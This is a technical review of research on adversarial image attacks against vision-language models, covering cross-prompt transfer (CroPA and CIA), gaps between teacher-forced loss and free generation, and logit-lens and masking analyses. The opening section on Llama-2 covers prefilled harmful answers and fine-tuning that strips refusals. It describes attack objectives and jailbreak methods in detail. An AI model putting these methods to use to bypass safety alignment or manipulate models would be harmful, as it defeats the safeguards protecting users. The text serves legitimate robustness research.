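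Qi and colleagues tested how the start of an answer affects the rest by writing the start themselves. After five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama-2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and after 40 tokens in 57.0%, compared with almost none when it began its own answer. Most of the effect was present by the fifth token. Starting the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the base Llama-2 model's harmful answers from 68.6% of requests to 2.1%.

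These results are consistent with He and colleagues' finding that a few positions can redirect an answer, but the two criteria may select different positions. Llama-2's aligned version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests. Such a regular opening probably has low entropy, so a ranking by entropy could skip the tokens that decide whether the model refuses. A caption may open with a stock phrase that fits any picture, with the first real choice coming later, at the name of the animal. Position in the answer is therefore a better guide for refusals, while entropy may be better for descriptions. Neither study tested the other's criterion on its own task.

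The early concentration also results from training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, and the rate of harmful continuations when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the original aligned model on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose only to 4.6% when they strongly limited changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens during fine-tuning and weakly limited changes to those of later tokens.

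*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change from training in stages. It measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Staged training roughly tripled the total suppression compared with a standard method. At positions 20 to 100, the average suppression over three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A jailbreak of a model trained this way would have to overcome suppression well beyond the opening words, so a profile that stops after the first few answer tokens could miss the positions where the attack succeeds or fails.

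## Why an adversarial image works with one prompt and fails with another

An attacker may optimise the altered cat photograph so that the model answers "dog" to the question "What animal is this?". If a user then asks for a description of the same image, the model may still describe a cat. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *cross-prompt transfer* for the ability of one adversarial image to work with prompts it was not made for. Yang and colleagues used the likelihood profile to look for the reason this transfer fails, and plotted the target's cross-entropy at visual, user-input and generated positions in one figure. The figure supports their intuitive explanation less than it seems to.

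### Attacks that score only the answer

Luo and colleagues compared three attacks, all of which compute their loss on the answer alone. One uses a single prompt. Another adds up the losses for several prompts $x_1, \dots, x_k$, so that the same change $\delta$ to the image $I$ has to produce the target answer $T$ for all of them:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{j=1}^{k} -\ln p(T \mid I+\delta,\ x_j)$$

Their own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), also adds a disturbance $\eta$ to the prompt's token vectors and adjusts it to make the target less likely:

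$$\min_{\delta}\, \max_{\eta}\; -\ln p(T \mid I+\delta,\ x+\eta)$$

While the attack is being made, the prompt vectors are disturbed, so the image has to make the model produce the target even when those vectors make that output less likely. The test prompts are ordinary text, without the disturbance.

Luo and colleagues usually targeted the answer "unknown", which VLMs rarely give. On BLIP-2, with pixel changes of at most 16/255, the summed-loss attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.34 with one prompt and 0.71 with ten, while CroPA reached 0.86 with ten. With 100 prompts, the summed-loss attack had an ASR of 0.69 and CroPA 0.92.

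Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of prompt vectors used in each attack. Ordinary prompts cover only part of the space, and CroPA's disturbed prompts extend beyond that part. In a two-dimensional plot, the disturbed prompts barely overlapped with the originals, although each disturbed token vector was still closest to its original token. Such plots don't preserve distances well, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

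### The explanation behind CIA

Yang and colleagues instead argue that the attack fails when the prompt changes because the image keeps a bias towards its original content. In a cat image attacked only through the model's answer, the decoded tokens still mostly fitted the cat, and "cat" had a lower cross-entropy than "dog".

Some answers to CroPA images fit this account. With "poison" as the target, BLIP-2 answered one prompt with "the horse is eating the poison". The attack added the target word but left "the horse" in the answer.

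Yang and colleagues also put the false sentence "This image shows [target]" before ordinary prompts. This alone gave an ASR of 0.744 for "dog", 0.559 for "poison" and 0.450 for "fish", but only 0.113 for "unknown". BLIP-2 therefore often repeats a false claim about an object when the claim is in the prompt.

That experiment doesn't test what their Contextual-Injection Attack (CIA) does. A sentence in the prompt is part of the model's input, so later positions can attend to it. CIA changes only the image. It makes the false sentence more likely in the model's output at the prompt positions, but that output is not fed back to the model as input.

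### Three losses for three regions

CIA adds the visual and user-input positions to the attacker's objective. With $C_i(t)$ as the cross-entropy of token $t$ at position $i$, its three losses are

$$L_v = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{visual}} C_i(\text{dog}), \qquad L_t = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{user input}} C_i(d_i), \qquad L_o = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{generated}} C_i(y_i)$$

Here $d_i$ and $y_i$ are the tokens that the attack wants the model to predict from position $i$. (The score at the last input position belongs to $L_o$. Averaging within a region instead of summing would only change the relative weights.)

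| Loss | Where it applies | What it makes more likely, in the example by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $L_v$ | every visual position | "dog" |
| $L_t$ | user-input positions | "This image shows a dog" |
| $L_o$ | generated positions | "This image shows a dog, it sits on the table" |

The attack minimises a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\left[\beta L_v + (1-\beta) L_t\right] + (1-\alpha) L_o$$

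The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the image and text regions count relative to the answer, and $\beta$ divides that share between the two regions. In the main experiments, the answer had less than half of the total weight.

$L_v$ falls as "dog" becomes more likely at any visual position, including those that would otherwise represent the background. In LLaVA 1.5, however, a real object's name ranked first at only about a quarter of the object's patches. A low $L_v$ may therefore reflect a state that no ordinary picture produces, even a photograph of a dog.

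Minimizing the loss also affects the answer only indirectly, by changing vectors in earlier layers that later positions can attend to. An image could therefore reach a low $L_v$ through changes that barely affect the answer.

### Success rates and the success criterion

Yang and colleagues tested 21 target words on three models, with prompts for classification, captioning and visual question answering. The bound was again 16/255.

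| Overall ASR | One prompt | Several prompts | CroPA | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.370 | 0.471 | 0.675 | 0.835 |
| LLaVA | 0.049 | 0.263 | 0.339 | 0.591 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.283 | 0.386 | 0.405 | 0.624 |

CIA scored highest on BLIP-2 for 20 of the 21 targets. The exception was "bad", for which CIA scored 0.370 and CroPA 0.625. CIA's average score was 0.925 for common objects, 0.846 for harmful ones and 0.734 for words such as "sure" and "sorry". Yang and colleagues suggest that the last group is harder because its words have little connection to anything visible. But CIA scored 0.976 on classification prompts with "no", which has no visible form either. Luo and colleagues tested other targets on Flamingo and found no link between success and a target's meaning, frequency or length.

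These rates depend on what counts as success. Luo and colleagues required the answer to match the target text exactly. In the code published by Yang and colleagues, the example command sets "dog" as the keyword to check, separately from "dog dog", the text that the attack optimises. This suggests a looser criterion, under which any answer containing the keyword succeeds. "A dog in this image", an actual answer to a CIA image, would pass the keyword check but fail the exact match. So would "the horse is eating the poison", which Yang and colleagues present as an incomplete success for CroPA.

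A keyword can also appear in an answer even if the attack did not cause it. Many of the question-answering prompts are yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a chair noticeable in the image?" In the single-prompt attack on BLIP-2, question answering had the lowest ASR of the three tasks for all 19 targets other than "yes" and "no". The ASR for "yes" was 0.390 on questions and 0.036 on captions, and for "no" it was 0.322 and 0.071. Ordinary correct answers probably account for much of the higher ASR on questions. Measuring how often the model gives these answers for unattacked images would show how much to subtract from the ASR.

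The baselines raise another problem. Both groups report results for the target "unknown" on BLIP-2.

| ASR for "unknown" on BLIP-2 | Luo and colleagues, exact match | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.34 | 0.133 |
| Several prompts (ten in the first column) | 0.71 | 0.326 |
| CroPA | 0.86 | 0.555 |
| CIA | – | 0.816 |

An answer that matches the target exactly also contains it, so a keyword check should give equal or higher rates than an exact-match check on the same answers. The rates in the second column are much lower. The test images differ, and Luo and colleagues include image-specific questions, but their figure for CroPA is still 0.84 without those questions. CroPA therefore seems to have performed worse in the comparison with CIA than in its original test, and the original result is slightly higher than CIA's 0.816. CIA's lead may come partly from weak baselines,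 at least for this target.

### What the profile shows

The figure by Yang and colleagues covers the visual positions (32 on BLIP-2), then the prompt, then the generated answer. It compares full CIA with versions that use only the visual context or only the text context, and with a method identified in the discussion only as "the baseline method".

The baseline only slightly changed the target's probability at the visual and user-input positions. Each single-context version had the lowest cross-entropy in its own region, while full CIA had the lowest at the generated positions.

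| Attack on BLIP-2 | Region where it had the lowest cross-entropy | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, visual context only | visual positions | 0.487 |
| CIA, text context only | user-input positions | 0.447 |
| CIA, both | generated positions | 0.835 |
| CroPA | – | 0.675 |

A low cross-entropy in one input region isn't enough for cross-prompt transfer. The visual-only version had a much lower ASR than CroPA, whose objective has no term at the visual positions, and the text-only version did slightly worse still. A low cross-entropy in one region may not be necessary either, since CroPA images succeed with most prompts even though they still appear to carry much of their original content.

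Full CIA gained 0.465 over the single-prompt attack, more than twice the combined gains of the visual version (0.117) and the text version (0.077). The model may need consistent evidence from the image and the text before it stops identifying the cat, or the combined objective may simply make the target answer more likely. The figure fits the second explanation at least as well, because the generated positions are the only region where the order of the three CIA versions is known to match their success.

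The interpretation of the ablation also depends on whether the single-context versions kept the answer loss $L_o$. They are described as using "only" one context, which could mean either. If they dropped $L_o$, an image optimised solely for "dog" at the visual positions made the model give the target about half the time, which would be good evidence that the change at those positions affects answers. If they kept it, the visual term only raised the ASR from about 0.37 to 0.49.

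### Measuring what the attack optimised

CIA searches for pixels that lower the cross-entropy at visual and user-input positions, so a plot showing low cross-entropy there confirms that the search worked but does little to explain why the image transfers. Any attack with $L_v$ in its objective would probably produce such a plot, whether or not $L_v$ contributed to its success. The profile of an attack whose objective covered only the answer is more informative about transfer.

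A fairer test would measure the cross-entropy of "dog" at the visual and user-input positions of many CroPA images. If the diagnosis is right, images with lower cross-entropy there should succeed with more new prompts, even among images that do equally well with the prompts used to make them. This test would hold the attack method fixed and use a score that the attack never optimised, whereas the ablation compares a handful of methods that differ in several ways.

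A low answer loss on the attack's own prompts during optimisation is similarly a poor guide to how an image will do with prompts that the attack has not seen. Luo and colleagues compared several settings of a CroPA variant, and the one with the highest ASR did not end with the lowest loss. During one run, the loss rose slightly while the ASR increased considerably. Part of the reason is that CroPA's disturbance makes the prompts harder as the attack proceeds, so the loss is not measured under constant conditions.

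### Why the prompts differ

On BLIP-2, the distributions at the visual positions are the same for every question, so whatever makes an image succeed with some prompts and fail with others must arise at the user-input positions or later. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the same CIA images had an attack success rate of 0.930 on classification prompts and 0.719 on question answering. Low cross-entropy at the visual positions might still help explain why one image transfers better than another.

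The last input position offers a simpler explanation than leftover cat tokens. Suppose the attack raises the log-probability of "dog" relative to its strongest competitor by 5 for every prompt. The numbers below are invented and assume one-word answers.

| Prompt | Strongest competitor | Margin of "dog", clean | Margin of "dog", attacked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What animal is this?" | "cat" | −4 | +1 | "dog" |
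| "Is there any cutlery here?" | "no" | −9 | −4 | "no" |

The attack is equally strong in both rows. It fails in the second because "dog" is a strange answer to a question about cutlery, so its likelihood starts much further below that of the model's preferred answer. Optimizing on one prompt about animals doesn't make the attack stronger than that prompt requires. Adding more prompts to the objective would help because the attack would also be optimized for cases like the second row.

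An analyst can test this account by measuring the target's margin at the last input position on clean images. The attack should later succeed on the prompts where that margin is already relatively good. If these margins predict the failures well, there is less need to explain the failures by original content left over at the earlier positions.

Several published results fit the idea that an attack works better when its target is a natural reply to the prompt. For "dog", CIA reached 0.995 on classification and 0.782 on question answering. In another test, BLIP-2 was given a CroPA image aimed at "dog" and asked whether any bicycles were visible and, if not, what was in the image. It answered "no bicycles visible in this image". For "unknown" on Flamingo, Luo and colleagues instead found a higher score on questions, with 0.98 on image-specific questions and 0.34 on captions. "Unknown" is a more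 natural reply to a question than a caption.

Starting distance can't be the whole story, though. Luo and colleagues point out that "not sure" is a reasonable thing for a VLM to answer, yet CroPA reached only 0.55 with it on Flamingo, against 0.87 with "metaphor". The attack can apparently push some words further than others. (Exact matching may also penalise "not sure" if the model continues the sentence.)

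### A reproduction with the opposite ranking

*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CroPA experiments and confirmed their main findings. For the target text "unknown" on Flamingo, it reported an attack success rate of 0.771, close to the original 0.74. CIA, which was included as a baseline, came last.

| ASR on BLIP-2 | Several prompts | CroPA | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
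| All targets, Yang and colleagues | 0.471 | 0.675 | 0.835 |
| All targets, Mittal and colleagues | 0.710 | 0.796 | 0.370 |
| "Bomb", Yang and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.707 | 0.936 |
| "Bomb", Mittal and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.843 | 0.420 |

On Flamingo, which Yang and colleagues had not tested, CIA reached 0.438 for "bomb" and CroPA reached 0.823. CIA's overall rate of 0.370 on BLIP-2 equals the rate that Yang and colleagues reported for the single-prompt attack, but this is probably a coincidence because the rates for the individual tasks differ.

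The success criterion could explain part of the reversal. Mittal and colleagues, like the original CroPA study, count an attack as successful only if the model outputs the exact target text. CIA's example target is a whole sentence, and an answer such as "This image shows a bomb" fails if the expected text is "bomb". The attack may therefore have worked as designed in many of the trials that the reproduction counted as failures.

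However, the change of criterion can't explain why the other attacks did better in the reproduction, because switching from a keyword match to an exact match can only lower a rate. CroPA rose from 0.675 to 0.796 and the several-prompt attack from 0.471 to 0.710, so the implementations, images or target words must also have made a difference. The two overall averages cover different targets, but the "bomb" rows show the same pattern. Scoring one set of generated answers with both criteria would show how much each factor contributes.

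In the reproduction's BLIP-2 results, the rows for "unknown" and "I am sorry" match the Flamingo rows to four decimal places on every task, for both the several-prompt attack and CroPA. Two different models would not produce identical figures by chance, so at least some of the baseline figures labelled BLIP-2 probably belong to Flamingo. Mittal and colleagues also don't discuss in the main text why their ranking contradicts the one Yang and colleagues published. CIA's advantage over CroPA is therefore unconfirmed, but this reproduction isn't careful enough to rule it out.

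In the same study, Mittal and colleagues modified CroPA to start from an image whose vision-encoder output already resembled that of a generated picture of the target. The average ASR on BLIP-2 rose from 0.796 to 0.921, and the ASR on captions rose from 0.614 to 0.946. This supports the general idea that moving the image's internal representation towards the target helps with new prompts. The evidence comes from a different intervention, so it doesn't depend on the cross-entropy that CIA optimises.

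If the benefit came from making the image represent the target, however, the ASR should rise more for an object than for a phrase that is hard to depict. It rose by 0.083 for "bomb" and by 0.080 for "too late". Mittal and colleagues also measured how closely the pixel changes for "bomb" matched that word according to CLIP, and the score rose only from 21.80 to 23.09. A better starting point may simply make the optimisation easier, which they also propose.

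### Other images and other models

A pixel change that works across prompts may not work across images or models. Luo and colleagues reported success rates near zero when they applied the same pixel change to different images. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have closely related designs but different language models, and CroPA attacks transferred between them in 8% of trials in one direction and 6% in the other. Schaeffer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found that image jailbreaks optimised on one VLM rarely worked on others.

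Mittal and colleagues report a much higher success rate of 51% for CroPA when transferred from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, but they count any wrong answer as a success in this test, while the earlier 8% counted only the exact target. An image that makes InstructBLIP call the cat a "rabbit" would count towards the 51% whether or not it made "dog" more likely.

They left CIA out of these comparisons because it showed "negligible transferability" across images and models, but they give no figures. They attribute this to CIA adapting its changes to one image and to one model's way of representing images and text. This is plausible, since both $L_v$ and $L_t$ use one language model's output distributions. But CroPA's targeted rates between models were also below 10%, so a near-zero rate for CIA would not show that the additional losses made transfer worse.

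## When the target scores well but the model does not say it

An attack on the cat photograph can give "A dog." a good score under teacher forcing while the model still writes "The cat is asleep." when it answers freely. The teacher-forced score measures how likely "dog" is after "A", even if the model would never have started with "A".

### A low average with the wrong first word

The numbers in this three-token example are invented.

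| Target token | Probability | Cross-entropy | Most likely token at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.30 | 1.20 | "The", at 0.60 |
| "dog" | 0.98 | 0.02 | "dog" |
| "." | 0.99 | 0.01 | "." |

The mean cross-entropy of 0.41 looks close to success, but under *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes its most likely token, the answer starts with "The". The next word then depends on the distribution after "The", which the teacher-forced run did not compute, and "cat" may well be the most likely word there. If the model instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, it writes "A dog." 29% of the time.

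The problem is harder to see with a longer target. If nine tokens with probability 0.98 follow the same "A", the mean loss drops to 0.14, although the model is no more likely to start with "A". *AmpleGCG* (2024) found this pattern in failed attacks on text-only models, where the average loss was low and every target token except the first ranked near the top.

Averaging the loss over tokens also gives every token equal weight, even when some errors matter more than others. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, studied models that are given a screenshot and write the coordinates of a click one digit at a time. A wrong digit in the hundreds place moves the click by at least 100 units, while a wrong digit in the ones place moves it by at most 9. They also show that an average over possible digits can mislead. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.48, "8" 0.16 and "9" 0.36, the expected digit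 is 5, but the model writes "1". They optimised the attacks under teacher forcing but judged them by the click the model produced in free generation. Their targeted attack succeeded in 45% of trials on one model and 63% on the other.

A low enough loss does rule out the gap. No token's loss can exceed the total, so if the total is below $\ln 2$, every target token has a probability above 0.5 and is the most likely token at its position. Greedy decoding then picks the first target token, which gives the model the same context for the next token as teacher forcing would, and so on to the end. For a target of $T$ tokens with mean cross-entropy $\bar{C}$, the condition is

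$$\bar{C} < \frac{\ln 2}{T}$$

This threshold is 0.23 for a target of three tokens, 0.069 for ten and 0.014 for fifty. If the loss is below the threshold and greedy decoding still doesn't produce the target, the scoring and decoding runs must have differed in something besides teacher forcing.

One such difference comes from saving the image to a file. The attack in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) stops once every target token ranks first at its teacher-forced position, but the study doesn't count passing this check as success. The check uses unrounded pixel values, while the saved image has only 256 levels per colour. Rounding to the nearest level can move a value by up to 0.5/255, an eighth of the 4/255 change that the study allows the attacker. A target that scored well can also fail under a different prompt or different chat formatting.

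### What *Image Hijacks* found

Arokiaraj and colleagues credit *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) with noticing, on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, that a low teacher-forced loss doesn't guarantee success in free generation, and that the gap between the two widens for longer targets. Bailey and colleagues state neither point. They optimised the image under teacher forcing and measured success separately, counting an attack as successful only if the model's free answer matched the target sentence exactly.

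By that strict test, they found hardly any gap on the model they attacked. With pixel changes of at most 16/255, the model's answers contained the target sentence for 99% of 1,000 held-out instructions. The rate was 94% at 4/255 and zero at 2/255.

Their transfer test comes closest to showing a gap between the target's score and the model's output. They optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together and tried it on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, but the success rate stayed at 0%. If the loss is an average per token and the target sentence has 12 tokens, a fall from 5 to 3.5 makes the whole sentence about 66 million times as likely, but its probability is still below one in a quintillion. The loss was never close to zero, so there was no reason to expect BLIP-2 to produce the sentence.

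A second target required the model to copy the user's text into a fixed template. It succeeded 73% of the time at a bound of 8/255, compared with 99% for the fixed sentence. This gap could be the source of the claim about longer targets, but Bailey and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of filling in the template correctly, and they don't report the teacher-forced losses alongside the success rates.

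Their jailbreak experiments show a different kind of failure. The target was an opening that agrees to a harmful request. Late in the optimisation, the model wrote this opening and then ended its answer without giving any help. The attack failed in these cases even though the model produced the target, because the target was only a stand-in for what the attacker wanted. The success rate was 92% when pixel changes were limited to 16/255, but only 64% with no limit.

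### Nine images with a gap

*Corrupted but Correct*, a paper for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, is mainly about this gap. Arokiaraj and colleagues used the target "A coconut." to attack Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 200 COCO photographs. They first altered each image to attack the vision encoder alone, with no text prompt, then continued with the captioning prompt and the teacher-forced target. They grouped the images by the loss after the encoder-only stage and by the model's free answer.

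| Group | Images | Encoder-only loss | "Coconut" in the free answer | Change in P("A") under attack | "A" was the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | below 0.5 | yes | −0.249 | 23.7% |
| Gap | 9 | below 0.5 | no | −0.277 | 11.1% |
| Resistant | 153 | 0.5 or more | not a criterion | −0.328 | 11.8% |

Only nine images, or 4.5%, show the gap as the study defines it. Of the 47 images with a low encoder-only loss, 38 (81%) led the model to mention a coconut. The 153 resistant images do not show the gap, because their loss was not low after the encoder-only stage.

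The attack made "A" less likely in all three groups, by 25 to 33 percentage points, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. This looks like the blocked first token from the example above. For eight of the nine gap images, "A" was not the most likely first token, so its probability was at most 0.5. The mean loss of the three-token caption in that context was therefore at least 0.23, regardless of the other two tokens' probabilities.

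But the first token can't explain why some images were susceptible and others weren't. "A" was not the first choice for 29 of the 38 susceptible images either, yet the model mentioned a coconut in all 38 answers, presumably through other wording such as "The image shows a coconut". An unlikely "A" can prevent the exact caption without preventing the word "coconut", so the measured success rate depends heavily on the success criterion. Arokiaraj and colleagues note that an exact-match test would give 0% for all 200 images, while their keyword test gives 38 successes.

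### A rank that never changes

Arokiaraj and colleagues attribute the gap to the second token, "coconut". After "A", it ranked 3,488th for every image in every group, with and without the attack. They call this an "architectural constant" of the model in this context and say the attack cannot influence the language model at all at this step.

Given the inequality between rank and probability, this rank means the caption's average loss is at least 2.72, so it cannot be near zero in the same context. The rank is just as hard to reconcile with the low encoder-only loss of the 47 images. If that loss is also an average over the caption, a value below 0.5 means a total below 1.5, but "coconut" alone would contribute more than five times that total.

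The constancy also suggests that the image had no effect on the reading after "A", a possibility that Arokiaraj and colleagues do not consider. Even a small change in the logits reorders tokens this far down the list, and the layer-by-layer ranks they report for "coconut" do vary with the image and the attack.

Repeating the measurement with a blank picture would quickly test whether the image is reaching it. If "coconut" still ranks 3,488th after "A", the image isn't being used. Identical values for all 152,064 logits across two unrelated photographs would show the same problem, because they should never match exactly.

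Other studies also make it unlikely that the second token is generally a fixed barrier. Bailey and colleagues got LLaVA to produce whole sentences at the same bound of 16/255, and *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* reports targeted changes in how VLMs describe images at 4/255 or less. Qwen2.5-VL could still be an exception for "coconut", but a constant rank is poor evidence for that.

### Ranks from the connector to the last layer

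*The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) had already used the logit lens to track how words rank at each layer while a VLM describes unattacked COCO photographs. Arokiaraj and colleagues applied the same idea to attacked images. They recorded the rank of "coconut" at the connector's output, just before the language model, and after each of the language model's 28 layers. A negative shift means the attack moved the word closer to the top. The clean ranks in the table are derived from the attacked ranks and the shifts.

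| Group | Connector: clean | Connector: attacked | Shift | Last layer: clean | Last layer: attacked | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (38) | 14,438 | 8,714 | −5,724 | 18,978 | 15,224 | −3,754 |
| Gap (9) | 12,532 | 10,258 | −2,274 | 20,404 | 17,172 | −3,232 |
| Resistant (50 of 153) | 12,190 | 8,571 | −3,619 | 18,207 | 19,787 | +1,580 |

They conclude from these figures that the language model, which they call the decoder, determines the outcome. In their account, the attack corrupts the vision encoder to a similar degree in every image. The decoder then amplifies the corruption in susceptible images and suppresses it in resistant ones, where "coconut" is further from the top than it was without the attack. The change of direction occurs around layers 15 to 18.

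The word "amplifies" doesn't fit the table. In the susceptible group, the shift shrinks by about a third between the connector and the last layer. It grows only in the gap group, where the model never mentions a coconut, and only when measured in raw ranks. As a share of the clean rank, the shift falls in both groups, from 18% to 16% in the gap group and from 40% to 20% in the susceptible group. By the last layer the two groups differ by only 522 ranks, so this measurement hardly reflects whatever led the model to say "coconut" in one group and not the other.

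The shifts are also small changes in probability. Thousands of tokens have nearly equal logits this far down the ranking, so a slight change in one logit moves a word by thousands of places. Assume, for illustration, that the logits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The last-layer shift then corresponds to a rise of about 0.26 in the logit of "coconut" in the susceptible group and a fall of 0.10 in the resistant group. If the softmax total stays the same, the word becomes roughly 30% more likely in the first group and 10% less likely in the second. To make a model say a word, an attack normally has to make that word hundreds or thousands of times as likely at the position where it appears.

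Arokiaraj and colleagues recorded both the visual positions and the position that generates the answer, but don't specify which of these the last-layer ranks in the table come from. If they come from the visual positions, the model discards the final vectors there, so those vectors can't influence the answer.

Comparing the connector with the last layer is also a problem because the logit lens tends to work poorly on vectors that have not yet passed through the language model. The depth at which it starts to work also varies by object. In examples from LLaVA, Veikherman and colleagues found that patches on a hat and a bowl decoded to the right word in the earliest layers, while patches on a plate gave nothing useful until the middle layers. A group average at layer 15 can therefore mix images whose content the lens already decodes with images whose content it doesn't. Trucks and trains were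 especially common among the susceptible images, and none of the birds or beds were susceptible, so the groups contain different mixes of objects.

### Whether the decoder decides the outcome

The claim about the decoder requires the encoder to treat susceptible and resistant images alike, and the evidence for that is weak. At the connector, the shift is 58% larger for susceptible images. Arokiaraj and colleagues call the two shifts comparable, but they don't report how much the shift varies from image to image.

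The groups also differ at the encoder by construction, because an image is classed as resistant when the encoder-only stage fails to bring its loss below 0.5. Any later difference between the groups, including one in the decoder, may result from how well that stage worked.

Another of their results points the same way. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to tell susceptible from resistant images using the vectors at the connector's output. Its ROC-AUC was 0.858 on attacked images and 0.630 on the clean versions. They warn that this may be circular, because the encoder-only loss that defines the labels comes from the same representation the probe receives. A circular result would support neither side, but if the result is sound, the groups are already distinguishable before the decoder does anything.

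They also tried to predict the encoder-only loss from nine properties of the images, such as texture and object size, but explained only about 7% of the variation. From this they infer that susceptibility is invisible in the pixels. The abstract gives −0.050 as the strongest correlation, for a measure of texture within objects, but the results include −0.275 for texture over the whole image and −0.299 for fine detail. Both are weak but statistically significant. Failing to predict the loss from simple image statistics doesn't make either the encoder or the decoder a more likely cause.

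Work on other models offers some support for the idea that the language model plays a decisive role. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on unattacked pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. Models that answered "yellow" encoded the visual evidence as strongly as models that answered correctly, so a VLM can hold the right information about an image and still give another answer. An attacked image might fail for a similar reason, with "coconut" present internally but the language model still preferring the original description. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) examines whether VLMs' internal vectors shift even when a change to the image leaves their answers the same.

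*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that optimises only against the vision encoder and still changes the answers of several open models. In one example, the decoder did not stop the corrupted signal, and the VLM described a military tank as an ambulance. Decoders may still matter in other cases, but this result makes it hard to accept Arokiaraj and colleagues' claim that encoder defences are likely to be insufficient because the encoder doesn't determine the outcome.

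The paper's abstract generalizes to all autoregressive VLMs, but its limitations section restricts the findings to one model and one target caption. That section also describes the layer-by-layer results as correlational, because the researchers could not get activation patching to work on this model. The study reports no control with random noise or an unrelated word, so the fall in the likelihood of "coconut" in resistant images might be a side effect of disturbing the picture rather than the result of something in the decoder acting against the attack.

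The difference in sign at the last layer holds despite these objections. The attack moved "coconut" towards the top in the susceptible group and away from it in the resistant group, and chance is an unlikely explanation ($p < 0.001$). The reported effect size, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.579, means that a randomly chosen susceptible image shifted further towards the target than a randomly chosen resistant one about 79% of the time. (The plot of all 28 layers describes movement towards the target as positive and the table describes it as negative, but the groups end up on opposite sides in both.) Both groups had moved towards "coconut" at the connector, so they diverged inside the language model. The language model may have counteracted the attack in some images, or it may have applied the same processing to vectors that the encoder-only stage had already made different.

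## Testing whether a position causes the changed output

To learn whether a vector affects the answer, an analyst has to change the vector and see whether the answer changes. The layer-by-layer ranks from Qwen2.5-VL only describe what a vector decodes to, so they can't show whether the language model resisted the attack.

The probability of "dog" at a patch comes from the unembedding matrix, but the patch influences the answer through attention, which lets other positions take information from it. Attention multiplies the patch's vector by two other matrices. One produces a *key*, which helps determine how much attention the patch receives, and the other produces a *value*, the content it passes on.

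In a toy model, each patch vector might have two coordinates. The unembedding matrix uses only the first to score "dog", and attention passes only the second on to the answer. An attack that adds 3 to the first coordinate makes a rare "dog" about 20 times as likely at the patch without changing the answer, while adding 3 to the second can change the answer without changing the token likelihoods at the patch. In a real model these directions overlap, so an attack often changes both the likelihoods and the answer, but it can change either one alone. In a robot-control model with tampered weights, for instance, *FlipVLA* (2026) attributes most of the damage to keys at the visual positions, which change how other positions attend to the image.

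### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL for the colour, material or shape of an object in ordinary photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether their classifiers still detected evidence inside the model of both the object and its correct attribute. The classifiers detected both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

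The classifiers make mistakes, so the study also derives a lower bound. With $\mu$ as the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence,

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence detected, original image})}{P(\text{no evidence detected, noised object})}$$

where both probabilities are taken over the errors. For LLaVA, the classifiers found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that they found none in about 69% once moderate noise covered the object. For Qwen the bound is 61.0%.

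The bound assumes that when the evidence really is missing, the classifiers miss it at least as often as they do on the noised copy. This assumption could fail because a classifier might pick "yellow" when an object is banana-shaped, whatever its colour, and the noise hides the shape too. The classifiers also combine readings from all layers, so some of the "unused" evidence, such as the colour evidence in Qwen's last layers, may have become readable too late for the model to use.

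Veikherman and colleagues then multiplied the attention weights from text positions to the object's patches by about 7.4 in every layer, before rescaling all weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with detected evidence supports their diagnosis, although about three quarters of those errors remained.

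### Masking visual positions

The simplest intervention removes some of the visual vectors before they enter the language model:

1. Run the adversarial image and confirm that the attack works.
2. Replace the vectors at a chosen set of visual positions with zeros or with an average visual vector.
3. Let the model answer freely and record whether the attack still succeeds.
4. Repeat with other sets of the same size, and mask the same sets in the clean image.

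Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localization then Neutralization*, slid a window along the visual vectors of Qwen2-VL and set everything inside it to zero. The image came from the attack by Bailey and colleagues, with a fixed target sentence and pixel changes of up to 32/255. The attack success rate hardly changed at most window positions and collapsed only when the window covered a few narrow spans. Averaging over all visual positions could easily hide such a sparse effect.

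The result shows that those spans are necessary for the attack. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also claim that a sparse subset can sustain the full attack by itself, but they report no experiment that tests this. Such a test would keep the attacked vectors in the critical spans and restore all the others to their clean values.

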